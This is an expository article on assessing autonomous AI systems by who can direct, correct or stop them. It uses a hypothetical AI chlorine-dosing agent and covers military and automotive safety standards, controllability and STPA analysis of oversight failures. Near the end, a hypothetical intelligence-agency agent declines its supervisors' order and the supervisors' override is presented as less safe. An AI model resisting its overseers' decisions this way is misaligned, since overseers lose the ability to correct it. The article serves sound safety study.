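# Control-based risk assessment of autonomous AI systems: who can control the system, and what follows for hazard and responsibility

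## What control, hazard and responsibility mean for an autonomous system

In control-based risk assessment, an analyst asks who can direct, correct or stop an autonomous system, how well and how fast. The analyst then uses the answers to help rate the system's hazards and determine those people's duties. Engineers have long reasoned this way about weapons and cars, and the same reasoning now extends to AI agents. These are software systems that are built around one or more AI models and take actions, such as running code or operating equipment. When a system acts by itself and someone gets hurt, the central question is who could have prevented the harm, and whether that settles how dangerous the system was and who is responsible for the harm.

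### An example: chlorine dosing at a town waterworks

In a hypothetical town waterworks, an AI agent sets the chlorine dose. Chlorine kills disease-causing germs in drinking water, so too low a dose lets them reach the taps, and far too high a dose makes the water harmful. The agent reads the sensors, picks a dose every few minutes and sends it to the pumps.

A model developer trained the AI model. An integrator built the dosing product around that model and connected it to the plant. The utility owns the waterworks, bought the product and decided what the agent may do there. A duty operator watches the plant from a control room, usually alone at night. The residents drink the water from the plant.

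The model developer and the integrator are both *developers*, since each builds part of the product. The utility is the *deployer*, since it puts the system to use and sets its permissions, and the person in the control room is the *operator*. With a consumer product, one person may be both deployer and operator. Real chains are longer, and *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) adds the organisations that gather training data, the volunteers who write open-source libraries, the cloud companies and the regulators. With so many contributors, it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for an outcome. This is known as the problem of many hands.

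### What control requires

Control is a stakeholder's ability to direct, correct or stop a system in time to affect the outcome. A stop button alone does not provide it. Suppose the agent starts to overdose the water at three in the morning. The duty operator needs the authority to override it without waking a manager. She needs information, ideally from a sensor other than the one that misled the agent. She needs time to act before the water leaves the plant, and a means of acting, such as a manual pump control that still works if the software fails. She also needs the skill to set a safe dose by hand. More of one does not make up for a lack of another. An operator with full authority and an hour to spare will still do nothing if her screen shows a normal reading.

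According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access (roughly, the knowledge she needs), self-control and intentions that fit her role. The first two conditions largely overlap with the five requirements above. The other two concern the person rather than her position. Someone having a seizure lacks self-control, and someone who cannot be bothered lacks the right intentions. It seems better to keep motive out of the definition of control, because an operator who could have stopped the pump and chose not to did have control, which matters when deciding whether to blame her.

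Handing over control can go wrong. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, recommends keeping the transfer within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and warns of uncertainty on both sides while it happens. The operator may not know the current pump speed, and the agent may still be sending doses. The specification also allows the controller to be a human or another external agent. *Controllability* therefore has a wider meaning than control. It is the likelihood that a person or an independent mechanism can avert harm once the system misbehaves. A simple relay that cuts off the pump above a fixed dose makes the waterworks more controllable even when no operator is present.

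An organisation can also appoint an overseer but give her very little control over the system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

### Control before, during and after use

People exercise much of their control over an autonomous system before switching it on, when they choose its design, permissions and task. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how organisations doing regulated work can restrict which data and systems an agent may reach, and keep certain decisions for people. At the waterworks, the integrator can build a maximum chlorine dose into the pump controller. The utility can let the agent recommend doses but not set them, or use it only to schedule maintenance.

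During use, an operator controls the system by approving or interrupting its actions. The operator might confirm each dose, or let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight, in which someone halts, changes or overrides a single output before it does damage.

After the system has acted, the remaining forms of control are reversal and repair. The utility can flush the mains and warn the town, but it cannot take back water that someone has drunk, so control after the fact helps only to the extent that the action can be reversed. Repair also includes slower work that Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people study the system's behaviour over days or weeks and then recalibrate, retrain or redesign it. These changes also serve as control before the next incident.

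Stakeholders usually have very unequal amounts of these kinds of control. The model developer shapes the model in training and can update it later, or perhaps cut off access to it, but does not see the plant. The integrator has the most control at the design stage. The utility has the widest choice, since it picks the task, the permissions and the number of people on the night shift. The duty operator has control almost entirely during use, and how well she can exercise it depends on the integrator, which chose her alarms, and the utility, which decided what else she has to watch. Residents have little control over the system, though they can complain or buy bottled water.

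### Hazard, severity, exposure and risk

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. SEBoK's *System Safety*, an article in an online handbook of systems engineering, quotes the US military standard, which counts any existing or possible condition as a hazard if an accident could result from it and kill someone, injure someone or cause damage. A pump running above the safe dose is a hazard even while the water is still in the tank and nobody is ill. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be. *Exposure* is who or what could be harmed, in this case everyone supplied by the mains.

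The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) point out that on such a definition, a huge but very unlikely volcanic eruption can carry less risk than a moderate and likely one. They find the Act's definition too coarse for deciding what to do about a risk, and divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, meaning how susceptible the exposed people are. Engineers who find cracks in a bridge can close it to traffic, which reduces exposure but leaves the hazard unchanged. Control belongs under a fourth component that some analysts add, capacity, which covers the strengths and resources people have for managing the danger.

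A rough formula shows where control enters:

risk = P(hazard) × P(exposure, given the hazard) × (1 − c) × severity

Here c is controllability, the probability that a person or mechanism averts the harm once the hazard and the exposure are both present. Suppose an overdose begins on one night in 1,000 and will reach homes unless someone acts. If the operator catches nine in ten overdoses, harm occurs on one night in 10,000. Without the operator, it occurs on one night in 1,000. If the integrator fits a dose limiter that makes overdoses a hundred times rarer, harm falls to one night in 100,000, even without an operator.

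Control is only one of several factors that determine how dangerous a system is, and its value depends on the hazard. If a single faulty sensor feeds both the agent and the operator's screen, c is close to zero for that fault, however alert the operator is. Human intervention also introduces errors, as Gaube and colleagues point out, and an operator who overrides a correct dose creates a hazard. Safety standards mostly use ranked scores instead of such probabilities, because good figures for c are hard to obtain.

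Car makers have relied mostly on the driver to control hazards. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, argues that automation challenges the reliance on human control as a primary way to reduce hazards, and that engineers need to extend controllability to tasks that person and machine share. The change began well before self-driving cars, with anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control, which override the driver's braking when the vehicle becomes unstable.

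### Autonomy and capability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes autonomy from capability, which people often treat as the same thing. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and capability as how well the agent performs, for instance on benchmark tests. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from what an agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching, but can only call a calculator, has high autonomy and can do very little.

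Some sources tie autonomy more closely to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, notes that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, and that in one well-known scheme autonomy rises as AI becomes more general. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) takes a middle position, in which an agent's capability informs the autonomy that an organisation allows it but does not determine it. For each capability level, the framework sets the highest autonomy level that an organisation should permit, and the organisation may permit less. The waterworks example fits this position well, because the utility could install the same model either to advise on doses or to set them. If the model were weak, the utility would have good reason not to let it control the pumps, but capability alone would not be a reason to give it control.

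*Autonomy levels* are grades for how far a system acts without human involvement. The best-known are the six levels for driving in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from SAE International, a professional body of vehicle engineers.

| Level | Name | Who drives | Who must take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver | Nobody; the driver is already driving |
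| 1 | Driver assistance | The driver, while the system handles either steering or speed | The driver, immediately |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The driver supervises, while the system handles both steering and speed | The driver, immediately |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, while engaged | A "fallback-ready" user, when the system requests it |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system, within set conditions | Nobody within those conditions |
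| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, wherever a human could drive | Nobody |

The important break is between Levels 2 and 3, where the system begins to perform the whole driving task. The system's designers set its level, and the driver's behaviour does not change it. For example, *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*, a guide from the electric-car site EVKX, notes that a Level 2 feature does not become Level 3 when the driver looks away. The scale also does not rank danger. A Level 4 shuttle at walking pace may well be safer than a Level 2 car on a motorway.

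### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" has several meanings, and arguments about AI accidents often shift between them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish four, which *Hart on Responsibility* lists as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt the list in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. They assume that the people in question have the mental capacity to answer for their acts, and they treat moral responsibility as a separate category.

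*Role responsibility* is having a task or duty. For example, the duty operator has the task of watching the chlorine, and the utility has a duty to supply safe water. Porter and colleagues ask whether a role is clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. They say it is unrealistic to expect someone to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. If a utility has its operator answer calls about burst pipes while she watches the chlorine, her duties conflict.

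*Causal responsibility* is having contributed to an outcome. One suggested test for it is the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Suppose a sensor drifts low, the agent raises the dose to compensate, the pump has no limiter, and the operator, who would otherwise have caught the error, is asleep. Together these four facts were enough for the overdose to reach the town, but any three of them without the fourth were not. Each is therefore a cause, and nobody has to decide which was the main one.

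*Legal responsibility* is being answerable in law. To win a negligence claim in a common-law country, the injured resident would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. A criminal conviction generally also requires a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness.

*Moral responsibility* means deserving blame or praise. Porter and colleagues hold that an outcome is morally attributable to a person if she caused it, could practically have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. Blame requires that she also fell short of a moral duty or standard of care. Two of these conditions depend on the parts of control, because an operator without time or means could not have chosen otherwise, and one without information could not have foreseen the harm.

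An AI system can have tasks and be a cause, but on this account it cannot be legally or morally responsible. No legal system recognises it as a person, and it cannot choose to act differently. Philosophers disagree about whether this leaves a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which it seems no person can fairly be blamed.

Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for both liability and moral responsibility, but not sufficient for either. Vicarious responsibility is at least one exception in law. Ryan and colleagues observe that it can arise without any causal contribution, as when an employer must pay for an employee's negligence. If the operator negligently slept through her alarms, the utility might owe the residents compensation even though it had trained her properly and nobody else at the utility could have stopped the pump that night.

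## How safety standards score the control left to people

Safety standards score control by sorting systems into classes. Under the US military standard, analysts classify how much authority software has over a hazard and what else could prevent an accident. Under the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, they classify how easily a driver could prevent an accident. In both standards, the class helps determine how thoroughly developers must check the system.

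### How the US military standard rates software

The US Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E (2012) sets out how military programmes should find hazards and reduce the risks they pose. Analysts list a system's hazards and rate how severe an accident each could cause.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
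| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

One criterion is enough, so a hazard that could kill a single person is catastrophic. Environmental damage counts too.

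For most hazards, analysts combine severity with a probability rated from "frequent" to "eliminated", and a table gives the risk level as High, Serious, Medium or Low. If an accident could kill someone but is unlikely to happen during the life of the equipment, the risk is Serious. Engineers can use the record of similar valves to estimate how often a valve will stick, but most software is specific to one application, and the standard rules out basing its probability of failure on historical data. For software, analysts therefore consider severity together with the degree of control the software exercises over the hardware, which they record as one of five software control categories.

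| Category | Name | What the software does, and what can prevent an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | It controls safety-significant hardware, and no planned, safe intervention is possible in time |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | It controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or it displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | It issues commands that a person or another controller must complete, or it supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions; redundant, independent mechanisms also guard against each hazardous condition |
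| 4 | Influential | It supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting |
| 5 | No safety impact | It neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies safety-significant information |

A category applies to a software function in its setting, so the same AI model could be autonomous at one plant and have no safety impact at another. Analysts should reclassify old software when someone connects it to a larger group of systems.

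The category and the severity together give a software criticality index, from 1 for the most demanding checks to 5 for none. This is the full matrix in the 2012 text:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
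| 5, No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the *level of rigor*, which is how deeply the programme must analyse and test the software. At index 1, it must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. Index 2 requires the same work except the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing.

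A low index number in the matrix means that the programme must examine the software closely before anyone can say how dangerous it is, not that the software is dangerous. If the programme skips or does not finish the work required for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The level is Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 and Low for index 4. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal acceptance of the risk. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the people who will use the system must also agree. The score therefore directly affects responsibility, because unfinished checks lead to a documented decision by an identifiable official.

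*MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation on the software process (Smith, 2012), describes a last step after the work is complete, in which analysts use the results to reassess the hazard's overall risk.

Programmes can adapt the scheme to some extent. Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives a more detailed list of tasks for each level of rigor, which a programme may tailor if both the buyer and the developer approve. Some organisations are stricter than the standard. AEDC, a U.S. Air Force centre, treats software risks as High when the standard would rate them Serious.

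### Five designs for the waterworks

Suppose that a severe chlorine overdose could kill a resident, which makes the hazard catastrophic. The utility is considering five designs.

| Design | Control category | Criticality index |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sets the dose directly | 1 | 1 |
| The agent sets the dose, and an independent limiter has time to cut off the pump | 2 | 1 |
| An operator confirms each dose, with no other safeguard | 2 | 1 |
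| An operator completes each dose, with redundant, independent safeguards | 3 | 2 |
| The agent only recommends a dose, with the same safeguards | 3 | 2 |

The limiter does not change the index, because autonomous and semi-autonomous software have the same index when the hazard is catastrophic. The integrator therefore still has to analyze the agent's code. If the worst outcome were a few people in hospital, the limiter would move the index from 1 to 2, and the integrator could skip that analysis. Even in the catastrophic case, the limiter makes the town safer, and analysts can count it when they estimate how likely an overdose is.

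The confirm button adds less protection than it seems to. The operator must press it to complete a command to the pump, which meets part of the definition of redundant fault tolerant software. But the definition also requires redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition and redundant sources of safety information. The button doesn't provide a second source of information, so if the agent and the operator's screen rely on the same faulty sensor, the operator will see nothing wrong and confirm the overdose.

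To reach category 3, the integrator could install a second chlorine analyser with its own alarm, and a hardware limiter at the pump. These measures would protect only against overdoses. Underdosing is a separate hazardous condition, and the plant would need other safeguards against it because the limiter only caps the dose.

Smith later tried to put numbers on these distinctions. In *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (2018), he uses fault trees, which are diagrams of the failures that must combine to cause an accident. He assumes that the software always fails, that an operator errs once in 1,000 times and that a hardware safeguard fails once in 10,000 times. If only the operator stands in the way, the accident follows one software failure in 1,000, and he places the software in category 2. He reads category 3 as requiring at least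 two hardware safeguards, and the chance that both fail is:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

These numbers are illustrative. One of Smith's examples for category 2 also has two hardware safeguards and the same probability of one in 100 million, so the probability alone does not determine the category. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. The operator's error rate is perhaps the weakest assumption. If the agent proposes a dose every five minutes, she will press the button 96 times in an eight-hour night, nearly always for a correct dose. Experiments on monitoring and takeover are a better guide than a standard figure to how many bad doses she would catch.

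An agent that only gives advice can still fall outside category 4, "influential", because that category covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard uses only for marginal or negligible harm. Advice on a dose that could kill someone is safety-critical, so the best available category is 3, and without redundant safeguards the design falls back to something like category 2. The matrix has an index for influential software and a catastrophic hazard, but the definitions leave little that could belong there. An agent that predicts when a pump needs servicing could be influential if a bad prediction would cause, at worst, a modest repair bill.

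The rest of MIL-STD-882E is similarly cautious about relying on people. It ranks ways of reducing risk from most to least effective: removing the hazard, making the design safer, adding engineered safety devices, adding warning devices, and finally using signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For catastrophic and critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on that last group alone. On this ranking, telling the night operator to watch the chlorine more carefully is one of the least effective things the utility could do.

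### The case for giving AI functions less autonomy

The required checks are especially hard to complete for AI. Engineers can review ordinary code and measure how thoroughly their tests exercise it. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) write in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* that current analysis methods do not work on a trained machine-learning system, and that testing every input would take too long even for most small ones. They conclude that nobody could complete the full index 1 work for such a function. Without that work, the programme would have to record the function's risk as High under the standard.

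Nagy and Sivapragasam, funded by the US Navy's ordnance safety office, propose reducing the function's autonomy until it qualifies for category 3. Developers would first establish whether a function depends on learned approximations or on a sample of the possible data. If so, they would have to show that conventional code could not do the job. They would then justify any autonomy by documenting whether a person, or ordinary hardware and software, could check the function. If no check is possible, they would have to describe its weaknesses, expected success rate and training data sources, and whether anyone independent would review them. Nagy and Sivapragasam developed the proposal using a fictional system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages and giving one to the wrong person counts as catastrophic.

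At the waterworks, the integrator would first have to explain why a fixed formula could not set the dose from the water flow and the chlorine reading. It seems reasonable to ask the same of anyone selling an AI agent for a pump.

Category 3 does not solve the whole problem, because Index 2 still requires an analysis of the software's architecture and design. The same paper lists as an open question what such an analysis would mean when even the developer has a limited understanding of the neural network. The better argument for the proposal is that engineers know how to analyse safeguards such as a limiter or a relay, and can rely on them without understanding the network they guard.

 

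A person who serves as the check is harder to analyse, and the benefit then depends on how well she actually catches errors.

The Pentagon has been reviewing the standard for several years. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a working group chartered in September 2021 could revise the standard, cancel it or adopt a non-government one. By October 2024, a technical team had identified 62 gaps. If the working group recommends a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approves it, the Air Force will prepare MIL-STD-882F in stages and then plan an 882G. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1, an amendment of September 2023, as the most current version. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* web page lists the update among the working group's tasks and calls it imperative to develop system safety further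 for autonomous systems and AI. For now, developers of military AI work with categories that predate today's agents. Monkhouse finds similar categories in an earlier edition, MIL-STD-882C.

### How ISO 26262 gives credit for the driver

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical and electronic systems malfunction. Its use may spread beyond ordinary cars. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) describes how to apply it in a military setting, where the existing military standard gives little detail on which measures suit each level of risk.

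Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, give the standard's description of risk as:

R = F(f, C, S)

Here f is how often the hazardous event occurs, C is controllability and S is the severity of the harm. Analysts classify an event by rating its severity, the probability of exposure to it and its controllability. These ratings determine the event's *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), which sets how rigorous the development must be, with ASIL D the strictest. Events that need no ASIL receive the label QM, for ordinary quality measures.

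Here controllability covers only the reactions of the people in danger. Ratings range from C0, for events that are controllable in general, to a class for events that are difficult or impossible to control. The driver's ability to react therefore counts in the car maker's favor, since a fault that most drivers could handle leads to a lower integrity level than an equally severe fault that they could not.

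European research projects brought the idea into car safety in the early 1990s. They sorted hazardous events into five levels, from nuisance to uncontrollable. A later project tested the approach in vehicle simulations, and Monkhouse reports that the results correlated with analysts' earlier desk-based ratings.

Engineers also use controllability to set limits on what a faulty system can do. For example, they might specify that a car must never exceed the acceleration the driver demands by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second. For an electric car with a motor in each wheel, studies of drivers' responses led to a limit of 30 kilowatts per tonne on the difference in power between a pair of motors, because a larger difference could turn the car too sharply. If a fault would exceed the limit, the car reduces the power or shuts the motors down. Limiting faults to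 what drivers can handle is a more convincing use of controllability than assuming that drivers will cope.

The ratings rely heavily on expert judgment. Monkhouse considers this workable for an industry that changed its products slowly and kept much the same driver controls for a century. But the experts assume the driver is always in charge of the car and aware of what is happening around it. Engineers have also usually assumed they can make a faulty system safe by switching it off, which works only if somebody is ready to drive without it.

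### A steering fault with and without a driver

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. The paper uses a lane-keeping feature to show how much easier the assessment is when a driver is paying attention.

If the feature suddenly steers out of the lane with extreme force, the driver cannot correct it even with both hands firmly on the wheel, so the hazard requires a safety mechanism built to ASIL D. Engineers can use a fairly simple one that limits the steering force and needs no cameras or software to interpret the road.

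The feature can still let the car drift gently out of the lane, within the limit. An attentive driver will probably steer back, so analysts might rate this fault C1, and the result is usually QM. Another standard, ISO 21448, then applies. It covers hazards from a system's limited perception or poor decisions, even when nothing has broken. The developers might accept one lane-keeping failure every 1,000 hours and demonstrate that rate in road tests.

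Without a driver, the gentle drift is just as severe and the car is on the same road, but nobody will steer back, so the fault is uncontrollable by a human. The force limiter does not help, because even a gentle drift can take the car into the next lane. The car has to notice and correct the drift, so strict requirements spread from a simple limiter to the sensors and software that perceive the road. A failure every 1,000 hours was acceptable when a driver corrected it, but it would now mean an uncorrected lane departure every 1,000 hours.

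A Level 3 system sits between these cases, because a driver is present but may need time to take over. Werling and colleagues find that existing standards alone cannot show that systems at Level 3 or above are safe. They replace some of the lost human control with redundancy, and give an example in which a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. The estimated probabilities of failure are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, which allow for the chance that even the perfect sensor will fail eventually. The car fails to brake only if at least two sensors miss the pedestrian:

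p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

That is about one failure in 90,000 encounters. To reach the same estimate by testing the car as a whole, engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops without a failure. The reduction in testing depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues adopt this assumption for a first analysis because a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar work differently. If heavy spray blinded the camera and the lidar together, the true failure rate would be higher.

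### Controllability when nobody is driving

Engineers disagree about how to rate controllability when a car has no driver. In *Controllability and Driving Automation*, Shah and Ibarra (2025) object to how the rating affects suppliers whose parts play no role in driving automation. These parts work and fail in the same way in any car. Yet when no human can intervene, analysts must either rate the parts' failures as uncontrollable, which raises development costs and makes them harder to reuse, or depart from the standard by using another method. Shah and Ibarra suggest broadening the definition of controllability, but warn that the change must not introduce new risks.

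Whether the stricter rating is excessive depends on what replaces the driver. Monkhouse explains controllability using air suspension. If the suspension sets the car at the wrong height, the handling changes, and a warning light lets the driver adjust. An automated car that receives the same warning could slow down by itself, and it seems reasonable to credit the supplier for that. But the supplier deserves no credit if the car never receives the warning, or if the fault also disables the function that would slow it down. The new definition would therefore need to require the corrective mechanism to be independent of the fault.

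The ISO/IEC specification's broader view, that the controller need not be human, suits a driverless car or an unattended waterworks, but it makes "controllable" less informative. A high rating could mean that a person can intervene or that a machine can, so the rating alone doesn't show whether a person could have prevented the harm.

Monkhouse and colleagues focus more on cars in which a person and a machine share the driving. They cite human-factors research suggesting that automation affects drivers' ability to spot hazards, react and retake control. Their model divides driving into planning the journey, choosing manoeuvres and operating the controls. It also represents how the person and the machine each perceive the road, so that analysts can look for hazards that arise when their perceptions differ. They tried the model on three driver-assistance systems and concluded that analysts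 would need a method to use with it.

Monkhouse developed an assessment method in her 2022 thesis using STPA, a technique that traces accidents to unsafe control actions. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle in front, illustrates the kind of hazard the method must identify. If that vehicle brakes sharply, the system's braking may be limited to less than a full emergency stop, so the driver has to brake. The driver may not know this, or may have stopped paying attention because the system usually brakes enough. An accident could then happen even though every component worked as designed, and a rating that assumes the driver is alert would miss the cause.

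Monkhouse tested her method on features with different levels of automation, including a highly automated vehicle that she analysed with engineers from the company Oxbotica. She regards the results as a proof of concept and says practitioners still need to try the method in product development.

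## Mapping who controls what and who has which duty

Control categories and integrity levels apply to one function and one hazard at a time. In the cruise-control accident, every component worked, but there was a mismatch between what the driver expected and what the system could do. Similar mismatches can arise between organisations.

Suppose the chlorine sensor at the waterworks rinses itself for ten minutes every night, on a schedule that the utility took from the sensor's manual. The sensor reads close to zero during the rinse. The agent averages the last two hours of readings, so the rinse lowers the average by only about 8% and the dose hardly changes. The utility then complains that the agent reacts too slowly to changes in the river, and the integrator releases an update that makes the agent respond to the last five minutes of readings instead. The next night, the agent treats the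 rinse as a real shortage of chlorine and raises the dose far above the safe limit.

The sensor worked, the agent met its specification, the integrator had tested the update, and the utility had followed the manual. The agent's control category and criticality index were both 1 before and after the update, and neither value is a reason to compare the software with the sensor's rinse schedule.

To find such problems, analysts can map who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. They can also map who has which duty and look for places where the two maps don't match.

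### Accidents as failures of control

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed the accident model STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). The hazard analysis technique built on it is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises Leveson's view that most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control. Fault trees and similar methods instead start from broken parts.

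*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains the STAMP model in terms of control loops. A system is safe while it stays within limits called *safety constraints*. A *controller* keeps it within those limits by giving commands and using feedback to decide what to do next. The controller also relies on a *process model*, its beliefs about the thing it controls. If those beliefs are wrong, even a careful controller can give a dangerous command.

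A controller in this sense can be a person, a team or a piece of software. The dosing agent controls the pump, and the operator controls the agent.

Barrett and colleagues also report Leveson's observation that control often weakens over time. Organisations become complacent when nothing goes wrong, and people's process models fall out of date as the system changes. Investigators who fix only the event that set off an accident, for example by moving the sensor's rinse to a different hour, leave those weaknesses in place.

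### The four steps of STPA

Analysts begin with *losses*, which are outcomes the stakeholders find unacceptable. At the waterworks, these include residents falling ill and the town going without water. The analysts then list the hazards that could cause each loss. In STPA, a hazard is a state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to systems that learn by trial and error, describes it as a worst-case method. The analysts don't have to estimate the probability of an overdose at this point. They turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "water with too much chlorine must not leave the plant".

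The second step is to draw the *control structure*. For the waterworks, it runs from the regulator at the top down to the pump.

| Controller | What it can do | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking-water regulator | Set chlorine limits and order the utility to change its practices | Monthly test results from the utility |
| Utility managers | Set the agent's permissions, the rinse schedule and the operator's duties | Shift logs and residents' complaints |
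| Model developer | Update the AI model | Fault reports from the integrator |
| Integrator | Update the dosing product and set its alarm levels | Performance data from the plant |
| Duty operator | Override the agent or stop the pump | Chlorine reading, dose and alarms on her screen |
| Agent | Set the pump's speed every few minutes | Chlorine and flow readings |

The last column shows the problem, which is that the integrator receives performance data but not the rinse schedule, and the operator sees a chlorine reading with no indication that the sensor is rinsing.

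In the third step, analysts ask how each command in the structure could become an unsafe control action. The four types are shown here for the operator's command to stop the pump.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The operator leaves the pump running during an overdose |
| Given when it creates a hazard | She stops the pump when the dose is correct, and untreated water enters the mains |
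| Given at the wrong time | She stops the pump after the overdosed water has left the plant |
| Lasts for the wrong length of time | She restarts the pump too soon, while the sensor is still reading near zero |

A command can come too late even if everyone acts promptly. Suppose overdosed water takes 30 minutes to leave the plant. The alarm sounds after 10 minutes, the operator needs another 15 to reach a manager for permission, and stopping the pump and closing the outlet takes 10 more. The whole response takes 35 minutes, but would take 20 if she could act without permission.

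The fourth step is to work out why each unsafe control action might occur. For example, the operator leaves the pump running during the rinse because she sees a chlorine reading near zero and a rising dose, and concludes that the agent is correcting a shortage. Her process model is wrong, because the water already had enough chlorine and is now getting far too much, but her belief fits everything on her screen. She has never had to think about the rinse, since it made little difference under the old software, and neither the utility nor the integrator realised that the update had changed this.

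This explanation suggests several remedies. The sensor could signal to both the agent and the screen when it is rinsing, and the agent could hold the dose steady until the rinse finishes. The utility and the integrator could agree to review changes together. Telling the operator to be more alert would help very little, because she was already watching the screen.

Analysts also look for commands that a controller gives correctly but that never take effect. The operator might press stop at the right moment, but a network fault could block the signal. She would have understood the process correctly, so the remedy would be a separate wire to the pump.

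### What changes when the system contains AI

Barrett and colleagues compiled a table of ways AI can weaken each part of a control loop, which analysts can use as prompts in the fourth step. For example, people may overestimate an AI system's abilities and give it a task it cannot do, or keep relying on what they knew about it before an update. A company that depends on an AI system may also recognise that it should switch the system off and still refuse. Barrett and colleagues expect commands with the wrong timing or duration to be especially hard to prevent, because an AI system can act much faster than the people supervising it.

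A hypothetical intelligence agency illustrates the prompts. An AI agent reads the chat messages of people suspected of planning terrorism and flags possible bomb threats to an intelligence officer. Supervisors check samples of flagged and unflagged messages and compare the agent's results with information from other sources. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified.

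The supervisors could fail to withdraw an agent that performs badly, or withdraw it too late. They could update it unnecessarily and cause new errors, or put it back into service wrongly believing it was safe. Barrett and colleagues suggest reasons for such failures. The supervisors might miscalculate the error rate from their samples and make the wrong correction. Or they might choose the right correction, but the plotters could switch to new code words while the update is still being tested and approved.

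One scenario illustrates how human intervention can make a system less safe. The supervisors order the agent to flag every message containing a certain term. The agent does not comply, because it has learned that this would overwhelm the intelligence officers with false alarms. The supervisors then impose the change, and the officers may miss a real threat as a result. The supervisors can override the agent but understand the situation less well than it does.

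So far, the framework covers only the operation of one simple loop, in which people supervise a process that contains AI. It leaves out layers of management and regulation, interactions between several AI agents, and AI that helps the human controller decide. The waterworks overdose would largely fall outside it, because the overdose began with decisions made by two organisations above the operator. Barrett and colleagues call their table preliminary and did not compare their approach with others. They found it straightforward to apply to the intelligence agency, but that agency was a hypothetical example they had created.

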